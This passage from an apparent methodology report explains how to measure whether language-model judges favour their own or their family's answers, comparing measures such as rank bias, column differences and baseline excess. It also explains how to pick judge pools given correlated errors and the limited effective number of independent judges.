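The best models almost always name the developer when it is one of the three largest, but they rarely name the exact model, especially a new one. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. *Know Thyself?*, which asked for the exact model, also reported poor results. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, so a judge that favours Claude might also favour Kimi K3.

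These figures probably overstate how often judges recognise authors in many assessments. Stories and opinion pieces leave more room for style than short factual answers do. Desai and colleagues also asked directly about authorship, and a judge that can name an author when asked may not think about authorship while scoring.

A developer can also train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the author from the text. The developer should train it on answers to some questions and test it on answers to others, so that it can't succeed by remembering particular answers. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a classifier for five model families, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They adapted a small language model separately to each family's writing. For a new text, the program compares the log-probability of every token under the five versions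 and chooses the family whose version predicts the text best overall. It limits the influence of each token, so that a few unusual words can't decide the result.

Ko and colleagues' classifier was right 99.7% of the time on kinds of text and model versions it had seen in training, and 98.0% on new kinds of text. Accuracy fell to 84.3% on new versions of the models, and to 74.3% when both the versions and the kind of text were new. A developer testing a pool has answers from the exact versions in it, so the two higher figures are more relevant. But the classifier was trained on about 30,000 texts per model family, far more than most assessments produce. Code can also reveal which model wrote it. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier that told five models' code apart with 95.4% accuracy.

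The same paper repeats a strict standard from earlier work, under which removing names is enough only if no such classifier exists. Few assessments of prose would meet this standard, but it may be stricter than necessary. A classifier can use differences that the judges ignore, and most of the judges seem to have ignored the story ingredients of Chae and colleagues.

Asking the judges has the opposite weakness, since it may miss what they can detect but don't report. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while reading, clearly separated their own news summaries from summaries by people. Telling one model's text from another's is probably harder. A developer who runs both tests learns what can be identified from the text and what the judges can report, but only the scores can show whether those clues affect the judges' verdicts.

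### What rewriting costs

If a test shows that judges can identify which model wrote an answer, some of the clues are easy to remove. Desai and colleagues report that models associate a mix of curly and straight quotation marks with Gemini, and spaces around dashes with Claude. A program can standardise both without changing the wording. Other clues are part of an answer's quality. The same models recognise GPT by its careful hedging, Claude by its fair treatment of opposing views and Gemini by its clichés. Editing these out would hide the author better, but it would also remove strengths and weaknesses that a judge should take into account.

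Even small edits can change how accurate judges are. Mahbub and Feng measured the effect of their two synonyms on all pairs with one correct answer, including those where the judge's own answer was correct. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. When they had a model restyle code, 2% of the rewritten programs no longer produced the same output. They could find and discard those programs by running them, but essays can't be checked that way.

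Replacing words with synonyms is also awkward when every judge in the pool wrote some of the answers. Mahbub and Feng edited only the judge's own answer, so a developer who copied their method would have to send each judge a different version of the answers, and the judges would no longer be scoring the same text. Editing every answer would avoid this, but Mahbub and Feng did not test it.

Showing each judge one answer at a time avoids the need to rewrite answers. St. Amand and colleagues found that judges recognised their own work less well when they saw answers singly rather than in pairs, and Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference. However, the developer can no longer have judges compare two answers directly.

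## How to measure whether judges favour their own work

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answer the same everyday requests, then had each model pick the better answer in every pair. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while three outside models, voting together, preferred them 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards its own work.

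To measure self-preference, a developer therefore needs to compare how often a judge picks its own answers with an estimate of how often those answers deserved to win. The methods below differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

If the questions have known answers, the developer can check each choice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models, on mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding tasks. They looked at the cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. A judge that picks its own correct answer shows *legitimate self-preference*. One that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one shows harmful self-preference, the kind that Mahbub and Feng tried to reduce. Two figures describe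 how common each is:

**legitimate ratio = own correct answers picked ÷ all own answers picked**

**harmful rate = own wrong answers picked ÷ all own wrong answers**

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 96.6%, so it was nearly always right when it picked itself. It also had a harmful rate of 86%, so when it was wrong it usually picked itself anyway. The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. A judge that had the correct answer in 95 cases out of 100 and always picked itself without reading anything would have a legitimate ratio of 95% and a harmful rate of 100%. A high legitimate ratio is therefore evidence that a model answers well, but it is little evidence of how well the model judges.

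The harmful rate is a better warning sign, but it covers only questions that the judge itself got wrong. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to check another model's solution, so the 86% could come from hard questions as well as from favouritism.

### Hold the answer fixed and change the judge

Many questions have no answer key, but the developer can still compare several judges' opinions of one answer. If the author's own judge ranks an answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the quality of the answer can't explain the gap, because they all read the same text. Ansari and colleagues use this gap as their main measure:

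**rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the author's own judge**

First place is rank 1, so a positive figure means that the judge favours itself.

Ansari and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had put to an AI reference service. Each model answered every question and ranked all eight answers. With names hidden, all eight models favoured their own answers. The average rank bias was 1.22 positions (uncertainty interval 1.18 to 1.26), where an answer can move at most seven positions in a list of eight.

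They then tested several explanations. Correcting for the order in which a judge read the answers did not change the bias. On a sample of 100 questions, they dropped the five scoring criteria and asked judges only to rank the answers by overall quality. The bias was then 1.26 positions. On 200 questions, they showed judges the names of the models that wrote the answers. This should have raised the bias if judges were favouring their own names, but the bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. In 200 simulated consultations where the models played doctors, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

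Two other measures, taken from the same judgments, give a different picture. *Score bias* is the score a judge gives its own answer, out of 5, minus the other judges' average score for that answer. *Win rate* is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own. The average ranks in this table follow from the win rates and rank biases that Ansari and colleagues report:

| Judge | Average rank it gave itself | Average rank from the others | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
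|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its rivals', yet scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. Terra probably gives all answers low scores, so its own can score low and still rank above most others. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge must assign one first place, one second place and so on, however severe it is.

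How often a judge prefers its own answers to its rivals' is a poor measure of favouritism, because it also depends on how good those answers are. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers below those of most rivals, but the other judges ranked them lower still. Opus 5 has the highest win rate in the pool, but much of it is deserved, since the other judges also ranked its answers near the top.

Rank bias is less suited to deciding which judge is the most biased. The other judges already placed Opus at about 2.0 on average, so it could raise its own answers by only about one position, and it raised them by nearly that much. Sol could have raised its own by 3.7. The other judges aren't neutral either, because each raises its own answer and so pushes the others down. If all eight judges raised their own answers by 1.07 positions, each would also push every rival's answer down by 0.15 on average, and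 the measured bias would be 1.22.

Judges also favoured their developer's models. The two judges from a family ranked that family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of itself. But including the second model in a family would have roughly halved the figure if that model had judged like an outsider, so it seems to share most of the preference.

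The main gap in this evidence is that physicians had not finished their own blind review of the answers. The judges contradict each other on any one question, so they can't all be right to rank themselves so high. But one of them may have seen a merit that the rest missed, and rank bias counts that as favouritism. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers only once per condition, so the study doesn't show how much the figures would vary from run to run.

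### Compare down the column

It is easy to make the wrong comparison even when every judgment is available. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measured family preference. One judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A judge's *support* for a family is the share of comparisons in which it prefers that family's answer, with a tie counting as half.

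If the results are laid out with a row for each judge and a column for each author, as in the small example with models A, B and C, there are two ways to look for bias:

**row difference = judge's support for its own family − its average support for the other families**

**column difference = judge's support for its own family − the other judges' average support for that family**

Qwen's judge gave Qwen a support of 0.620. Every comparison splits one point between two answers, so a judge's four support figures add up to 2. That leaves 1.380 for the other three families, an average of 0.460 each, and the row difference is 0.160. The other judges gave Qwen an average support of 0.544, so the column difference is only 0.076, which means that more than half of Qwen's apparent bias came from the strength of its answers.

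Yi had the opposite problem, because its weak answers hid its judge's bias. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the other families 0.501 on average, a row difference of −0.004, which makes it look fair. The other judges gave Yi only 0.421, so the column difference was 0.076, the same as Qwen's.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row difference | Column difference |
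|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Some last digits differ from a hand calculation because of rounding.)

A little algebra explains the pattern. Awuni and colleagues treat each support figure as the sum of three parts:

**support = 0.5 + strength of the author's family + affinity between judge and family**

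Strengths are relative to the average family, so the four of them add up to zero. If Qwen's strength is *b*, the other three average −*b*/3, and subtracting them from Qwen's leaves 4*b*/3 in the row difference. Going down the column, every figure contains the same *b*, which cancels. The affinities in each row and column also add up to zero, so if a judge's affinity for its own family is *g*:

**row difference = 4/3 × (b + g)**

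**column difference = 4/3 × g**

For Qwen, the part due to strength is 0.084, exactly the gap between 0.160 and 0.076.

Column differences work here because every judge has the same total support to give. Ordinary scores have no fixed total, so a developer who uses them must also adjust for how harshly each judge scores, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* did for the story ingredients.

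Averaged over the four families, the column difference was 0.067. Awuni and colleagues then checked whether differences in quality could still explain it. In a regression, sharing a family with the author multiplied the odds that a judge would support an answer by 1.31. Adjusting for each family's strength, the similarity of the answers' style, their length and the type of question raised the figure to 1.35. They also had people compare 400 pairs blind. On the 248 pairs where two people agreed and all four judges had given verdicts, adding the human verdict to the regression raised the figure from 1.45 to 1.47. None of these adjustments reduced the estimated bias, but smaller differences in quality could remain, because the two people agreed on only two thirds of the 400 pairs.

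The 0.067 may be too low. In 55.4% of cases, a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues gave each side half a point in these cases, so they can't show any preference for a family. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the average was 0.211, but Awuni and colleagues don't offer that as a corrected figure because selecting those pairs afterwards changes the mix of judges and questions.

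### How much of family preference is familiarity

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of every answer were to each judge. Text from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), against −1.38 (a perplexity of about 4) for text from other families.

They added this familiarity to the regression, measured as the difference in predictability between the two answers. The coefficient for sharing a family, in log-odds, fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

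This regression can't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the scale of the other coefficients even when it explains none of their effect. A third factor, such as similar training, might make an answer more predictable to a judge and also make the judge more likely to prefer it. Predictable answers may also be clearer, in which case a judge should favour them. To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experiment would have to vary how predictable answers are to a judge without changing their quality. Pombal and colleagues found that judges still favoured their own code among answers of similar perplexity, so familiarity may account for much of the bias in conversation but less of it in code.

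### Swap in another model's wrong answer

Ansari and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues both kept the answer and changed the judge. Roytburg and colleagues did the reverse in the control experiment described earlier, where they replaced a judge's wrong or weaker answer with another model's. Their measure is:

**excess = chance of picking its own inferior answer − chance of picking another model's inferior answer**

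If the judge is just confused by the question, it should fall for both equally, and the excess will be around zero.

This gives a way to test the high harmful rates that Chen, Wei and colleagues found. Roytburg and colleagues reran those tests, using the probability a judge gave to each answer in place of its final verdict, so their raw figures are not directly comparable with the 86%. They also reran the open-ended tests of Chen, Wang and colleagues and the news-summary tests of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. A few of the results:

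| Judge | Task | Chance of picking its own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

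Qwen2.5-72B did favour its own mistakes in mathematics, but by well under half of the raw figure. This estimate is based on only 20 wrong answers, because the model made so few.

Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and about half of the tests lost statistical significance. The 89.6% is an average of percentage falls, so it doesn't mean that each judge's true bias is a tenth of its raw figure. Some falls were larger than 100% because the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Llama-3.2-3B's figure for general knowledge, for example, fell by 167%. Results like that offset smaller falls, such as Llama-3.3-70B's 64%, which left a substantial bias.

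The baseline also changes which judges look worst. On coding tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw figures, 25.8%, but the largest excess over the baseline, 10.3 points. The baseline also complicates a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason before they choose. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they first reasoned at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning against their baseline, it reduced self-preference in some judges and increased it in several Qwen models.

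The method depends on the two inferior answers being equally tempting. If the other model's mistake is more obvious, the judge will reject it more easily, which will look like favouritism. If it is subtler, it will hide real favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again using only models of similar ability. Both results were consistent with the main one, but had wider margins of error. The excess also doesn't measure favouritism in cases where the judge's own answer was the better one. A judge that adds a point to its own good answers would pass this test and still distort a ranking based on scores.

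### Taking the measure of quality from outside

Another approach is to have people or uninvolved models say how good the answers are. The comparison that opened this section is the simplest version:

**bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − outside judges' win rate for the same answers**

For Qwen2.5-72B this gives 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the outside judges' judgements with people's on 100 pairs of answers, and they matched on 74.

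Under this measure, guessing looks like favouritism. A judge that guesses picks itself half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, it will seem to have a bias of 40 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that they paired with Llama-3.1-70B. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that this judge picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers just as often, so it was almost certainly guessing.

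Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoid this mistake with the multiplier in their equation. Leaving out smaller terms, the equation is:

**judge's score = judge's constant + multiplier × human score + self-preference + family preference**

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the constant is zero, the multiplier is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, one written by the judge and one by another model, the judge will give its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. A judge that guesses would have a multiplier near zero, so its failure to notice bad answers wouldn't count as self-preference.

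They applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human ratings for every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while Llama 3 8B marked itself down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, around 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale in some cases, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also small.

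The equation works only if people and judges rate answers by the same criteria. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and its own answers are short, this preference for length can cancel out its self-preference. Noisy human ratings also cause problems, because they capture only part of the true difference in quality and the rest can end up in the self-preference term.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids human ratings by comparing only answers of equal quality. Two outside models scored 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. LongCat-Flash picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of these pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so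 in 19.3%.

Those figures need a baseline, because a judge whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers will rarely pick the same answer in both orders. Yang and colleagues therefore had each judge compare pairs of other models' answers, chose one answer in each pair as the target, and measured how often the judge picked it in both orders. Subtracting this rate from the earlier figures left +0.307 for LongCat and −0.229 for Claude. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias.

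The baseline was also meant to remove the effect of a judge's general tastes, but it can't. Because either answer is equally likely to be the target, the baseline comes to half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a stable verdict, whatever the judge likes. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them will therefore still appear to favour itself.

### Why the results can all be true

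Ansari and colleagues found that all eight judges favoured themselves, and Awuni and colleagues found family preference in all four families. Roytburg and colleagues attributed most self-preference to other causes. These findings differ partly because the studies used different judges and tasks, but mainly because they define "favouring itself" differently.

In the earlier example, a judge misreads a passage and so picks its own wrong answer, "out of fear", over the correct "out of duty". If the other judges read the passage correctly and pick "duty", this judge supports its own answer more than they do, so a comparison between judges shows a bias. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison replaces the judge's answer with another model's "out of fear". The judge picks that too, so their comparison shows no bias. Both results are correct, because the judge gives its own answer an advantage but would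 give the same advantage to any model that made the same mistake.

A developer who wants an impartial ranking should care about the whole advantage that a model gains from having its own judge in the pool, whatever the cause. The comparisons between judges estimate this. To reduce the advantage, the developer needs to know its cause, because blinding does not correct mistakes that the model and its judge share.

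| What the developer has | What to compare | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | How often the judge picks its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers | The wrong answers are equally tempting |
| Rankings or pairwise verdicts from every judge on every author | The author's own judge and the other judges, on the same answers | The other judges are right on average |
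| Scores from every judge on every author | The same, after subtracting each judge's average | The other judges are right on average, and all judges spread their scores about equally |
| Human ratings of the answers | The judge's scores for its own and other answers that people rated equally | People and the judge value the same things |

When the correct answers are known, a developer can reasonably make both of the first two comparisons, since they share much of their data. When the answers aren't known, comparing judges is the practical choice, but a positive result doesn't show whether the judge or the rest of the pool was wrong. Experts could settle that for a sample of the answers on which the judge and the rest of the pool disagreed most, but estimating the average bias would require a random sample.

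## How to choose the judges and how many independent opinions they give

Every judge has faults, so a developer needs a pool of judges whose faults don't all skew the results in the same direction. The developer has to decide whether the models being assessed may also judge, how many model families to include, whether weaker models can help, and how much to spend.

### Contestants or outsiders

Margalit and colleagues had their contestants judge each other. *EigenBench* (2025) does the same, and ranks models by how well their behaviour fits a written set of values. Its method relies on the assumption that models that fit the values better are also better judges of the others. Using contestants as judges requires no outside models, but the number of scores grows with the square of the number of contestants. Ten models that all score one another and themselves produce 100 scores per question,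 while three outside judges would produce 30.

A judge that is not a contestant has no answers of its own to favour, but it may still favour its developer's models. If the contestants include models from all the large developers, nearly every strong judge will have the same developer as one of them. The pool should contain all of the contestants or none of them, because if it contains only some, only those models can favour themselves.

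The choice of judges often depends on the resources available. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had ten models diagnose 300 patients and required four scores for each diagnosis, or 12,000 in all, which was more than its experts could provide. It used three blinded judges from different developers (Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) and averaged their scores. It also collected 300 scores from panels of experts, which showed that the judges were consistently stricter than the experts and made it possible to correct for the difference.

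### An early case for several small judges

Verga and colleagues tested a three-model jury in 2024. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. They compared the jury with GPT-4 and with each of the jury's members. The table shows each judge's agreement with people on whether an answer was correct, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

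| Questions | GPT-4 | Best member of the jury | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, with several searches | – | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle, with several searches | – | 0.898 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.896 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all five sets, but it beat its own best member on only two. Haiku was the best member on some sets and Command R on others, and a developer without human labels wouldn't have known which to trust. The jury was more consistent, and was always close to the better of the two.

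The jury's lead over GPT-4 also came partly from the original prompt, which suited the jury's members better. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to "overthink" the task, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. This new prompt lowered the jury's kappa to 0.699, mainly because GPT-3.5 did badly with it.

### When a majority beats its members

The usual reason to expect a pool to beat a single judge is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the theorem requires that each voter be right more often than chance and that the voters be independent. If both conditions hold, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. On yes-or-no questions, three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority, and nine reach 90.1%. If each judge is right only 40%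 of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 35.2% with three judges.

Judges are independent if knowing that one got a question wrong doesn't help predict whether another will. Judges that work separately may still not be independent, just as two people who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistakes.

These examples give every judge the same accuracy, which a mixed-capability pool doesn't have. Suppose that three independent judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right in four cases:

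| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 |
| The strong judge and one weak judge | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216 |
| The strong judge and the other weak judge | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216 |
| Only the two weak judges | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| **Total** | **0.792** |

The pool is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong judge, so the developer would do better to use the strong judge alone. The weak judges correct the strong judge's mistakes in 3.6% of cases, but they outvote its correct answers in 14.4% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4).

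By the same arithmetic, if each weaker judge is right with probability *p*, the weaker judges help when 0.1 × *p*² is larger than 0.9 × (1 − *p*)², which happens when *p* is above 75%. A large enough group of weak judges would also work, but it takes about 40 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time to match one who is right 90% of the time. The developer could instead give the strong judge more weight.

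### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli tested how independent model judges are. Nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer.

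For each pair of judges, Kohli then calculated the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. To see what that costs, suppose that each judge's errors have variance *v* and that every pair has correlation *r*. The average of *k* judges' errors then has variance *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*, while the average of *n* independent judges' errors has variance *v* / *n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the *effective number of judges*, which is how many independent judges would carry the same information as the pool:

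**effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

For Kohli's pool this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1 / *r*, so adding judges with the same correlation would never bring the pool above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already give 1.95.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had erred independently at the same individual rates. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which the judges chose the better of two answers. This task is closer to most assessments than those in the other three tests.

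| Dataset | Effective number | Pool's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The pool beat its best judge only on MNLI, by a margin too small to be meaningful. The comparison is a little unfair to the pool, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge, which was not always the same one.

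Even unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, though, because the human annotators also disagreed considerably on most of the items that all nine judges got wrong.

People score higher than models on the same measure. Kohli simulated a group of ten people by drawing at random from the hundred human labels for each item, and got an effective number of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. The simulated people share only the items, so the drop from ten must come from some items being harder than others. On MNLI, the drop corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, so item difficulty explains only a small part of the models' 0.391. Real people have lasting habits, so they might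 be less independent than these random draws.

The problem persists in newer, larger pools. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three datasets. The effective number was 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. The pool's split of votes matched the split among the hundred people about as well as the labels of two to four people picked at random would have.

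Their data do show that a small pool of good judges can beat the best one:

| Dataset | All 32 judges | Best single judge | Five most accurate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 68.6% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| SNLI | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| AlphaNLI | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.8% |

Five well-chosen judges did better than all 32 on every dataset. They beat the best single judge by between 0.3 and 1.6 points, but Li, Yu and Li picked the five using the same items on which they tested them, so the gains could be smaller on new items.

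### Why judges make the same mistakes

Some errors coincide by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts:

**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

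Their version also uses the probability a model gives to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

Researchers grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the pattern was clearer in models trained to follow instructions. A pool of only the strongest models may therefore be less independent than a mixed one. These were open models from 2024 and earlier answering multiple-choice questions, but the low effective number of independent opinions from the 2026 judges suggests that the problem has lasted.

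Judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. With all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher scores than their accuracy explained. This included models from other families, so choosing a judge from a different family does not guarantee neutrality. The result is a correlation, because nobody has yet found a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

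Training can also link a judge to a contestant, because developers often train one model on another's answers, and the trained model can pick up the other's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the trained copies against each other.

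The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. On a set of 500 hard questions, the pair GPT-4o and Gemini scored 28.7% with the Mistral students and 37.1% with the Qwen students. Llama and Gemini scored 13.1% and 25.4%. GPT-4o and Llama scored only −1.5% and 1.0%, so leakage isn't inevitable.

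These students learned from only one teacher. When Li, Sun and colleagues mixed in other training data, the bias fell as the teacher's share of the data fell. Real models usually learn from many sources, but their developers seldom disclose them, so the people designing an assessment can't simply exclude every judge that taught a contestant.

### A pool can be fairer without being more accurate

The ceiling of about 2.6 applies to errors that the judges share. Averaging divides a bias unique to one judge by the number of judges, however correlated their other errors are. A pool may therefore be no more accurate than its best judge and still treat the contestants more evenly.

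Awuni and colleagues found that Qwen's judge gave Qwen 7.6 points more support than the other families' judges did. Qwen would keep that whole advantage if its judge were the only one, but in a pool with one judge from each of the four families it keeps a quarter, or 1.9 points. In the same pool, Yi gains 1.9 points from its own judge, Gemma 2.1 and Llama 0.9. Most of these gains offset each other, but Llama is left with a disadvantage of about one point because its judge favoured its own family least.

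Verga and colleagues found a similar evening-out on questions that needed several searches, where they compared the accuracy each judge reported for each author with the accuracy people reported. The gaps between the two affect a ranking only if they vary between authors. Their standard deviation across authors was 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the jury, which was lower than for any of the jury's members.

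Averaging can't do this when most of the pool favours the same contestant, so the pool's composition matters. Awuni and colleagues used the verdicts of a balanced pool, with one judge per family, as their reference. Using a pool in which one judge shared a family with one of the two contestants changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. Removing one family from the balanced pool changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of them, depending on the family. Using only Qwen's judge changed 22.1%, and using only Gemma's changed 58.3%.

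Not all of these changes come from family preference. Close comparisons can flip whenever the judges change, and Gemma's judge mostly picked whichever answer came first. The balanced pool can also be wrong, so a changed outcome may be more accurate. But family preference is large enough to matter. It averaged 6.7 points, and a quarter of that, 1.7 points, is more than the typical 1.09-point gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard. This comparison is rough because support and leaderboard win rates are different measures.

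### Rules for choosing a pool

Testing the candidates on questions with reference labels, before paying for the full assessment, is the only way to learn which judge is best and whether a pool improves on it. The test need not be expensive, because Kohli's estimates of the effective number of independent opinions stabilized after 200 to 300 items. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is less than half the number of judges. That threshold may be too strict, since the simulated people would have fallen below it on two of the three datasets.

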